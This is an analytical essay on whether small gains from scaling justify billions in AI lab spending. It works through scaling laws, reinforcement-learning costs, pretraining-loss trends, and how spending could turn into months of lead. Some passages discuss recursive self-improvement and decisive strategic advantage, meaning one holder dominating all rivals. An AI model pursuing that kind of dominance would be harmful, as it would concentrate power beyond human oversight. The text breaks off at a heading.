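# Winner-takes-all competition for AGI: can a small gain from scaling justify spending billions?

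## What the two arguments claim, and who makes them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled people can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better at that work than the best people. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are trying to build one or both. People in the field call them frontier labs because they train models at or near the best capability available. They are spending heavily. Cheeky Pint, a podcast that interviewed Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai in 2026, put Google's capital budget alone at $180 billion. There are two opposing arguments about whether this spending makes sense.

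The first argument is that a small improvement in a lab's odds of reaching AGI first could justify spending billions. Another $20 billion of chips might make the lab's next model only slightly better, and customers might pay little for the difference. But the better model could get the lab to AGI a few months before its rivals. If the first lab there takes most of the value AGI will ever produce, the $20 billion has bought a better chance at trillions of dollars. A lab that believes this will judge a data centre much more by how far it improves those odds than by next year's sales.

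The counter-argument is that a lab which spends this heavily may sell at a loss however the contest ends. If it loses, it has debts and a model that customers are leaving. If it ties, several labs offer nearly the same product and cut prices until nobody recovers the cost of research and training. Winning may not help much either, since competitors could match the new model within months, by which time the winner is already paying for the next one. If no competitor could catch up, a government might not let one company keep the proceeds.

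### From money to a product

"Selling at a loss" can mean two different things, and the difference depends on when a lab spends its money.

A lab first needs compute, the computing power it uses to research, train and serve its models. It can build data centres with specialised chips or rent capacity, sometimes under a take-or-pay commitment, which it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Its researchers then run experiments, many of them small training runs that test an idea before the lab tries it in a large one. Next, in a long run called pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to compute, data and model size. Because better algorithms also reduce the loss, researchers often measure effective compute, the amount of compute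 that older methods would have needed for the same result. The lab can sell the model only after further training turns it into an assistant or a programmer.

Serving cost is what a lab pays to run the finished model for customers. Full cost adds a share of the research and training behind it. If a hypothetical lab spends $10 billion on research and training, then $4 billion serving customers who pay it $9 billion over a year, it makes $5 billion over its serving cost but loses $5 billion on full cost. Closing down would make the loss larger, because the $10 billion is already spent. A lab can therefore have good reason to keep selling below full cost for years, and the counter-argument is about losses of this kind.

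Older software companies rarely had the problem in this form, since an extra user cost them almost nothing. In a16z's *Gavin Baker and David George on Positional Strategy in AI*, the investor Gavin Baker said that around 2021 and 2022, subscription software firms kept 80 to 90 percent of their revenue after direct costs. He expects AI labs to keep much less than that for a long time because their product uses so much compute, though he thinks they can still be very good businesses.

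### Three prizes that people run together

In this report, the prize is how much more finishing first is worth to a firm than not finishing first. Its size depends on what "winning" means, and people in this debate use the word to mean at least three things.

The most familiar is ordinary market profit from more customers, higher prices, and perhaps habits and contracts that keep buyers from leaving. Baker describes how an early lead could grow now that labs train models to reason by reinforcement learning. A large user base supplies material for improving the model, and the better model attracts more users. He thinks this loop is not quite operating yet in AI, though he sees early signs of it.

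Another prize is a self-reinforcing research lead. If AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems (recursive self-improvement), the lab with the best system also has the best researchers, and its progress may speed up while its rivals' does not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the turning point the "crossover", after which most of the effort to improve the AI comes from the AI itself. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post that summarises the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, calls the case for a fast takeoff one of the book's most controversial arguments and expresses doubt that it holds.

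The third is political or military dominance. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the case in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He points out that in the Gulf War, a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as lopsided, and that in a very rapid intelligence explosion a few months might be enough.

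Aschenbrenner is writing about the United States and China, though. Such an advantage matters enormously to a state, but it is much less clear how a company's shareholders would profit from it.

The prizes also differ in whether they give the race a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that a race needs a defined goal state, and that nobody talks of a "GDP race" because GDP has none. A decisive strategic advantage would be such a goal, but ordinary profit is not. A company that reaches AGI in March when its rival gets there in July gains only four months of better sales, though those may be worth a great deal. Anyone who claims that being first settles everything is therefore relying on the second or third prize, even if they are talking about revenue.

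A winner-takes-all contest gives the whole prize to whoever finishes first, while a winner-takes-most contest leaves some of it for the others. Say AGI is worth 100 to the industry. If the winner gets 100 and the runner-up nothing, finishing first rather than second is worth 100. If the winner gets 60, the runner-up 30 and the rest 10, it is worth 30. The winner still gets most of the prize, but the incentive to overspend is more than two-thirds smaller.

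### How the first argument reached the boardroom

The statistician I. J. Good published the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), before the companies existed. In the passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, Good reasons that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines. There would be an "intelligence explosion", and the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good wanted the machine built early because he thought human survival depended on it, but the passage doesn't discuss which company should own it.

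Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) added competition between projects to the argument. As Katja Grace summarises the relevant chapter in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), leading technology projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of their closest competitors, and the faster AI improves during takeoff, the larger the lead in capability that such a head start gives. A project that starts its takeoff just after the leader could therefore still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence.

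Grace's post also includes a dissent from the researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Budgets have since grown, and by the same arithmetic a team spending $180 billion a year would need a jump of roughly 55-fold, which is still very large. Christiano's larger point, that someone has to show why AI would behave differently from other technologies, does not depend on the exact number.

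Executives' statements are often cited as proof that the companies accept the first argument. Read closely, they support it to very different degrees.

Pichai's is the best documented. In July 2024, on Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), an analyst from Barclays asked whether the industry was about to overbuild. Pichai answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting for us". His reason was specific to Google, which could use spare capacity across Search, YouTube and its cloud business. That argument depends on having many uses for computers and would hold even if nobody ever built AGI. Earlier on the same call he had described the industry's models as converging on similar base capabilities, which someone who expected the winner to take everything would be unlikely to say. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported company revenue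 up 24 percent on the year and cloud revenue up 82 percent. This growth is good evidence for the spending as ordinary business, but little evidence about a race to AGI.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came nearer to the first argument in a September 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Heath, *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence* (2025). *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) reports him saying that "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate but that "the risk is higher on the other side". He argued that if superintelligence is possible in three years, a company that has built for five will be out of position for what he expects to be the most important technology in history. This claim is about timing, and the loss he describes is of products and innovation, so it mostly concerns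 the first prize. He gave no odds for three years or five, so the two risks cannot be compared. He also said Meta would survive a bust, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on continuing to raise money. The same bet is much more dangerous for them. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he was publicly warning about concentration, the outcome that would make first place so valuable.

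The most extreme statement, and the least well sourced, is attributed to Google's co-founder Larry Page, who supposedly said that he would rather go bankrupt than lose this race. The line comes from Baker, who told the a16z audience that Page "apparently said" it inside the company. No first-hand record has surfaced. Baker is also the source of another much-repeated description of founders' thinking. In an interview that Big Think excerpted, he said that the people who control the big technology companies believe they are racing to create a "Digital God" worth tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars, and that losing would threaten the company's existence. Baker is an investor reporting what he thinks other people believe, though he may well be right about the mood.

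The strongest version of the argument comes from staff at the labs. In *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) recounts raising worries about costs and competition with current and former OpenAI employees, who replied that none of it mattered because OpenAI would reach AGI first. Smith thinks this works only if "AGI" means something godlike that arrives suddenly, so that even a one-day lead wins everything for good. If it has one of its more common meanings, such as AI that out-reasons people or AI that replaces most jobs, costs and competitors matter as much as ever. He calls the reasoning Pascal's Wager, after the argument that a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. The comparison is fair against someone who refuses to put numbers on the odds or the prize, but it has less force against someone who offers a large, finite prize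 and a probability that others can dispute.

### Who makes the counter-argument

Smith is one of several writers who think AI could succeed while the companies building it do badly. Gary Marcus, in *China catches up*, argues that the labs' basic approach is easy to replicate, which leads to price wars and small or negative margins. *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, a July 2026 essay by the blogger thomaaaskirk, describes the labs' position as a "lose-lose" because a lab that keeps training better models loses its revenue to the cost, while competitors catch up with a lab that stops and undercut it. thomaaaskirk thinks Anthropic is about to show that a lab can make a profit, but worries about what comes later. If progress slows and cheaper models catch up, labs will have to compete on price, as sellers of a commodity do, and prices will fall towards the cost of serving the models.

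*AGI companies won't profit from AGI* extends this reasoning to the period after AGI is reached. Water companies and electricity generators keep everyone alive, but that alone does not earn them a profit margin. To charge more than cost, a firm must sell something its rivals cannot. The post claims that recursive self-improvement would erase such differences, as long as the labs have similar hardware and data. That condition matters a lot because the first argument is about a lab that has bought more hardware than the others. The post also concedes that the data labs collect after AGI might be enough to reward investors handsomely.

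Zuckerberg himself draws a historical parallel in extracts that Heath published in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*. He says that railways and internet fibre proved even more valuable than their promoters expected, but many of the builders took on too much debt, had a bad year or two and went out of business, and others then bought the assets cheaply. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) adds a reason to expect overspending, describing the frontier AI industry as prone to overconfidence and to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an uncertain auction tends to be whoever overestimated the prize most.

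### What has to be true for the first argument to work

The first argument depends on five conditions, each of which assumes the ones before it.

1. **Money buys a gain.** Extra compute has to make a lab's models appreciably more capable than they would otherwise have been.

2. **The gain becomes a lead.** A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. If every lab buys the same improvement, nobody's position changes. Much also depends on contest sensitivity, meaning how strongly a small difference in effort or capability changes the odds of winning.

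3. **The lead lasts or grows.** Recursive self-improvement could widen it. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, could close it, and so could open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

4. **The prize outweighs the cost**, once the lab has allowed for its real chance of winning and for what it would have earned in second place.

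5. **The winner can collect.** Customers, competitors, governments and the AI itself all have some say in this.

If each condition has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, all five together have about a 33 percent chance. How hard the conditions are to meet depends on the prize. For ordinary profit, the lead must last long enough to earn back the full cost, which could take years. For military dominance, the lead might need to be large only once, but then the fifth condition becomes the hard one for a private company. People who make the counter-argument can easily accept the first two conditions, but they mostly deny the third and the fifth.

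## How much capability extra compute buys

A lab can predict fairly well how far an extra billion dollars of compute will lower its next model's pretraining loss. It is much harder to predict what the lower loss will let the model do, and the case for spending depends on both.

The usual scaling law has this form:

loss = E + A × C^(−a)

C is the training compute. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The remainder, A × C^(−a), is the reducible loss. A sets its scale, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

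To calculate the loss, researchers look up the probability the model gave to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word), take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). This average is also called log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and at one quarter the loss would be 1.39.

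People still quote two early fits of the formula, though both are now dated. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), so ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the Chinchilla model, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that labs had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. With size and text in better balance, their fit implies an exponent of about 0.15, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30 percent.

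The Chinchilla percentage is almost three times the 2020 one, but it applies only to the part of the loss above E, the irreducible loss. The 2020 fit had no E, so its 11 percent reduction applies to the whole loss. The Chinchilla fit puts E at 1.69 and Chinchilla's total loss at about 1.94, which leaves about 0.25 to reduce. Ten times the compute cuts that 0.25 to about 0.17, which lowers the whole loss by less than 4 percent. Halving the reducible part would take about 100 times the compute.

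Neither fit describes a 2026 frontier model, since the data and training methods have changed. But under any law of this shape, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so each further drop of the same size costs a lab more.

### The GPT-4.5 episode

OpenAI tested the effect of extra compute at great expense with GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. Outside estimates put the model's training compute at around ten times that of GPT-4. The gain was modest. On AIME, a mathematics contest for strong school students, OpenAI reported about 37 percent for GPT-4.5 and 9 percent for its everyday model, GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, scored 87 percent.

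GPT-4.5 also cost developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. In April OpenAI told developers that it would remove the model from its API, and it did so in July, less than five months after the release.

Loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that the extra compute behind GPT-4.5 did lower its loss, although many people had concluded that pretraining no longer helped. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-4.5 has about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. He also sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's main line of models therefore took until 2026 to match GPT-4.5's loss. But a very large model is expensive to run, and customers could get better mathematics from a smaller one. A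 lab can evidently be a year ahead on loss and still have little that customers want to buy.

### Large gains at the same loss

GPT-4o and o3, a larger relative of o3-mini, support the same point. They had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). OpenAI takes a base model, such as GPT-4o, and trains it further to reason, partly by reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can mark. *Making sense of OpenAI's models* gives the AI Futures Project's best guess at how OpenAI's models descend from one another.

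Those scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI lists o3 at 147, a difference too small to matter here. It found that the best score in the industry had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At the faster pace, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 equals about a year and a half of progress by the whole industry, and almost none of that gain would have shown up in a lab's pretraining loss.

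Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that researchers measure loss on the raw model, before reinforcement learning begins. Reasoning models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so part of their advantage comes from compute that the lab pays for again with each question.

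Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that about half of the recent improvement in models with public weights happened without any fall in loss. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, computed the loss of the base model under each, and fitted a line that predicts the capability score from the loss and the release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models as a group. He is unsure whether the closed labs' models follow the same pattern.

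These gains are also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for a speed-up in four measures and found it in three. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no access to tools. Epoch suggests this is because labs had not aimed their reinforcement learning at work under such tight limits.

### What reinforcement learning costs

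The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that gains from reinforcement learning would soon become very expensive. He used two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first full reasoning model. They plot scores on a mathematics contest, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used for thinking about each question. Both scores rise steadily with each tenfold increase in compute, but the reinforcement learning score rises about half as fast. If a hundredfold increase in thinking compute raises the score from 20 to 80 percent, the same rise through reinforcement learning alone takes a ten-thousandfold increase. Ord estimated that matching the jump between two generations of GPT would take about a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

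The labs could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning compute because it began as a tiny share of their training budgets. Ord estimates that by October 2025 they had increased it about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. They can't repeat this, because once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, a further tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by more than five.

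The slowdown that this argument suggests had not appeared in the index by late 2026. Ivanov cites a current frontier trend from Epoch of 16.6 points a year, up from 14. Ord could still be right, because pretraining had started to improve again by then and could have offset the slowdown. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a reading that fits Ord's argument quite well, pointing out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. No lab's rate doubled twice. If large-scale reinforcement learning gave each lab a single increase in speed when the lab adopted it, then a lab cannot expect to get another by doing more of the same.

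### What happened to pretraining in 2026

OpenAI's November 2026 figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. The evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to the figures to work out how fast the loss had been falling (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The typical probability the models gave to the correct next token grew by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 17 percent a year in the second.

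The ratio depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's full range as four to ten times. Even the low end is surprising, because if compute had grown at a steady rate and nothing else had changed, the formula would have predicted the loss to fall a little more slowly each year.

Some of the surprise could come from how the results were measured. Mowshowitz relays a worry that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and he also notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. One possible cause is that newer models train on more code. Ivanov's results count against that explanation, at least for open-weight models, because his main result hardly changed whether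 he measured loss on web text, code or a mixture of other material.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the numbers but disputes what they mean, arguing that OpenAI was working through a backlog. It had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements together, and used the compute it had built up in the meantime. gw does not insist that this is true, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

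The backlog could account for part of the fast rate since February 2026. On METR's slopes, the loss fell by about 0.16 between February 2024 and November 2026, an average of about 0.06 a year, which is well below the recent rate. The old rate of 0.022 is also a poor guide to what a well-run lab would have achieved, because it includes the stall.

Anthropic's record gives some support to gw. Kaplan published the company's loss curve on December 4, 2026. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so the curves don't show which has the better base model.

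Neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR shows a change of trend when OpenAI's loss began to drop, although one would expect the models' measured abilities to improve faster if pretraining sped up this much. In a note of December 5, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed a possible reason, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, and both indexes let them write as many as are useful. A lab can therefore raise its scores by improving the base model or by training the model to make better use of these extra tokens. If OpenAI relied mostly on better use of extra tokens in 2024 and 2025 and mostly on better base models in 2026, its scores could rise steadily while its loss first stood still and then fell sharply.

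This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 well. It also means that a sevenfold acceleration in loss is weak evidence that OpenAI has pulled ahead of its competitors.

### Compute or better methods

None of these figures shows how much of OpenAI's 2026 improvement came from using more chips. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute instead.

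Outsiders cannot infer the increase in effective compute from the loss either, because they don't know E, the irreducible loss, for OpenAI's code. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.15, used here only for illustration, a fall of 0.156 over a year would require about 12 times the effective compute if the reducible loss was 0.5 at the start of 2026, and nearly 700 times if it was 0.25. A lab could plausibly get a twelvefold increase from a bigger cluster and a year of decent research, but a 700-fold increase would be extraordinary.

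There is better evidence on the longer trend. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which the compute needed halves every six to eight months. At that rate, methods become about three or four times more efficient each year. A lab with fixed hardware would still make rapid progress if it kept up with the methods.

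"Methods" here includes data, which may account for most of the improvement. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) collected a public training recipe and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of these recipes and datasets and compared them on fairly easy tests. Newer text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year.

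That is slower than the other estimates, perhaps partly because the models were so small. The largest used less than a millionth of the compute that outsiders estimate for GPT-4. Patel and Han suspect that better recipes matter mainly because they let a lab train very large models without the run breaking down, a benefit that tests on small models cannot show.

Tom Davidson, who writes for the research group Forethought, shows that the gains from compute and from better methods are hard to separate, because many improvements do little in a small training run and a great deal in a large one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at a small scale and four times as efficient with 100,000 times the compute. Davidson guesses that companies calculate their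 yearly gain from better methods by asking how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model. If this year's model used 3 units of compute and last year's methods would have needed 10, methods have become about three times as efficient. But if this year's methods at last year's scale of 1 unit only match what the old methods did with 2.5, the gain without the larger cluster is 2.5-fold.

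If two labs know the same techniques, the one that spends more on chips will get more out of them.

Labs also use compute to run the experiments that produce better methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of progress in methods is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With the same staff, doubling research compute raises the speed by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 37 percent. METR had attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI helping with the research. Tadepalli argues that this share drops below half after accounting for the extra compute that Anthropic would have had good reason to give its researchers. If that is right, a lab can buy a good deal of its progress in methods by spending more on compute.

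### When a small gain is worth a lot

A cut of a few percent in the loss can make a large practical difference if it takes a model past a threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes that had reached the same pretraining loss, and found that they did about equally well on the same tasks. On some tasks, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell below a certain level, after which scores climbed. These models had not had the kind of reinforcement learning that produced o3, so the study's close link between loss and ability applies only to raw models. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about pre-training GPT-4.5* describes the GPT-4.5 team's idea that a model predicts well by compressing text, and says that small improvements in loss can therefore lead to disproportionately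 large changes in what the model can do.

Economic thresholds can exist even when ability improves smoothly. Suppose a person does a 100-step office task for $100. An AI attempt costs $10, including checking the work, and a failed attempt costs another $150 to fix, including the person's time. If the model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it completes the whole task on about 37 percent of attempts, and the average cost is $105. If it gets each step right 99.5 percent of the time, it succeeds on about 61 percent of attempts, and the average cost is $69. An improvement of half a percentage point per step therefore takes the AI from slightly more expensive than the person to almost a third cheaper.

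The best reason to think that a small gain from scaling could be worth billions is that a model slightly better at every step may be the only one worth using for a whole class of long tasks, at least until a rival's model becomes reliable enough to do them too. For the lab that built it, the most valuable of these tasks may be the lab's own research.

But the lab must choose its budget before it knows where the thresholds are. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss chart. An extra $20 billion may take a model past a valuable threshold or leave it just short of one. Thresholds also differ between tasks, so total sales across the economy may rise fairly smoothly even though each task switches to AI suddenly. An investor who justifies the spending by one particular threshold, such as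 AI being able to run a research project alone, needs some reason to think that this budget will reach it and a smaller one won't.

### Turning money into months

A race depends on time, so it helps to convert a budget into a lead. Suppose two labs have equally good methods and the effective compute of each grows g-fold a year. One of them always spends m times as much as the other, and so has m times the effective compute. The smaller lab reaches the larger lab's present level after t years, where g^t = m. Solving for t gives

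lead in years = log m / log g

If methods become three times as efficient each year and labs also use three times as much compute, effective compute grows ninefold a year, or roughly tenfold. At the tenfold rate, doubling the budget is equivalent to log 2 / log 10 = 0.30 years of growth, or about 3.6 months.

| Budget relative to the rival's | Lead if g = 3 | Lead if g = 10 | Lead if g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
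| 1.1 times | 1.0 months | 0.5 months | 0.3 months |
| 1.5 times | 4.4 months | 2.1 months | 1.4 months |
| 2 times | 7.6 months | 3.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 10 times | 25 months | 12 months | 8.1 months |

As the field speeds up, a fixed advantage in spending gives a shorter lead in months, although each month then contains more progress. This would happen if AI itself began to speed up the research, which would raise g.

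The formula can also be used to estimate the lead gained from the extra $20 billion of chips in the opening example. If two labs each spend $100 billion a year and one adds $20 billion, it gains a little under one month at tenfold growth. The same $20 billion would buy three months only if each lab's starting budget were about $26 billion. Each further month requires raising the whole budget by another 21 percent. The lab also has to keep up the higher spending, because the lead disappears if it goes back to matching its rival. A promise that a modest extra sum will bring AGI "a few months" earlier than the competition is therefore plausible for a small lab but doubtful for one of the giants.

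These figures assume that every extra dollar becomes extra compute for research and training. In practice, chip prices and power supplies limit how much compute the money buys, and much of a company's capital budget is spent on serving customers. Google's budget also covers its other businesses, so the ratio between two companies' total budgets can be very different from m.

Treating effective compute as a single quantity is a bigger simplification. If Ord is right, an extra dollar spent on reinforcement learning may now buy much less than the average dollar did in 2025. GPT-4.5 used about ten times the compute of GPT-4, so the formula gives it a year's advantage if effective compute grows tenfold a year. It had roughly that advantage over OpenAI's later models in pretraining loss, yet OpenAI's own o3-mini beat it at mathematics.

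Other simplifications make the formula understate the benefit of spending. A follower with fewer chips gets less from techniques that work best at large scale, so its effective compute may grow more slowly than the leader's. Extra research compute can also add to the lead year after year. Suppose methods normally become three times as efficient in a year, and one lab doubles its research compute. On Tadepalli's model, its methods would be about 1.5 times as efficient as its rival's after one year, which adds about two months to its lead if effective compute grows tenfold a year. The gap would widen again in the second year if the rival could not copy the ideas.

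The assumption that labs have equally efficient methods is the hardest to defend. If a rival's methods are three times as efficient, a lab that outspends it two to one is still behind. Luck and management also matter. gw cites outside estimates that a lab's largest training runs take three to four months, which is about the lead gained by doubling the budget, so one failed run could erase it. OpenAI had more money than most of its competitors but, according to gw, spent two years failing to scale up pretraining. At tenfold annual growth, a rival would need a hundred times the budget to gain two years by spending alone.

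## How a small lead could grow into a decisive one

If recursive self-improvement begins, a lead of a month or two could be worth far more than the extra sales it brings, because the lab with the better model would also make faster progress on the next one.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the feedback loop into three stages. First, a more capable model supplies more and better research labour. Second, the extra labour raises the lab's total research effort, which also depends on how much compute it has for experiments. Third, the extra effort produces a more capable model, and the loop starts again. Any of the stages can be weak. A model might write code ten times as fast as a person and still barely speed up research, because the lab lacks the chips to run more experiments or because the easy ideas have run out.

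### The same three months, a larger gap

Suppose every lab's capability, measured in effective compute, doubles every six months. A lab three months ahead then has about 1.4 times its rival's capability (2^(3/6)), and this ratio stays the same as both improve. If the doubling time falls to one month, a three-month lead equals three doublings, and the ratio becomes 8 (2^3).

The table below tracks the capability of two labs. Each lab's capability doubles every six months until its own best model is good enough to run its research, and then doubles every month. The leader reaches this point in month 0, when its capability is set at 1.

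| Month | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.79 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.89 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 8 |

The follower stays three months behind throughout. The ratio grows only while the leader does research at the new speed and the follower is still at the old one. Once both have sped up, the new ratio is the old one raised to the power of the speed-up. Here that is 1.41^6, or about 8.

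The same rule applies to a lead that a lab has bought. If a lab spends $120 billion and its rival spends $100 billion, the lab has about 1.2 times as much effective compute. A sixfold research speed-up would increase that lead to 1.2^6, or about 3 times, while a twofold speed-up would increase it to only 1.44 times. The value of a small gain from scaling therefore depends heavily on how much AI speeds up research.

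The lead's growth also depends on the leader speeding up first. If every lab can rent equally good AI researchers, they all speed up together and the ratio stays at 1.2.

An eightfold gap equals 18 months of progress at the old pace. That is a big commercial advantage, but a lab 18 months behind isn't helpless. If the leader runs into a limit that nobody can pass, the follower reaches it three months later and the gap disappears.

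### When progress keeps accelerating

An intelligence explosion would require more than a single jump in speed. For progress to keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips, each doubling must take less time than the one before, even though good ideas get harder to find.

Software efficiency is the capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the lab's cumulative research effort doubles once. Suppose that AI does all the research and that doubling software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research each month. To double efficiency again, the lab must multiply its cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), but it now works twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

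If r is 1, every doubling of software efficiency takes the same time. Progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency. The table shows ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, with the first taking six months.

| r | Time for all ten doublings | Time for the tenth | Ratio from a three-month lead at the end |
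|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 148 months | 29 months | 1.1 |
| 1 | 60 months | 6 months | 1.4 |
| 1.2 | 38 months | 2.1 months | 2.6 |
| 2 | 20 months | 8 days | 32 |

When r is 1.2, progress accelerates, but a three-month lead produces a ratio of only 2.6 after more than three years. Even an intelligence explosion can leave the runner-up fairly close for a long time. If the first doubling after full automation took two months instead of six, all the times in the table would be a third as long, and a one-month lead would produce the same ratios.

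Nobody has measured r well. In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated it from the history of several kinds of software, with wide margins of error. The estimate for the chess engine Stockfish was about 0.8, which is too low for acceleration, but the estimates for some other fields, including computer vision, were above 1.

Daniel Eth and Davidson used this kind of evidence in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to argue that acceleration on fixed compute is quite plausible. Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated its extent in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Their central guess for r was 1.2, in a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less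 than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same time.

If AI advances three years' worth in one year, a three-month lead equals nine months at the old pace. With capability doubling every six months at that pace, the leader would be 2.8 times as capable as the follower. If AI advances ten years' worth in one year, the same lead equals 30 months, and the leader would be 32 times as capable. By Forethought's odds, a lead of a few months would probably grow considerably after full automation, but probably not enough to make the leader dozens of times as capable as the follower.

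### Experiments need chips

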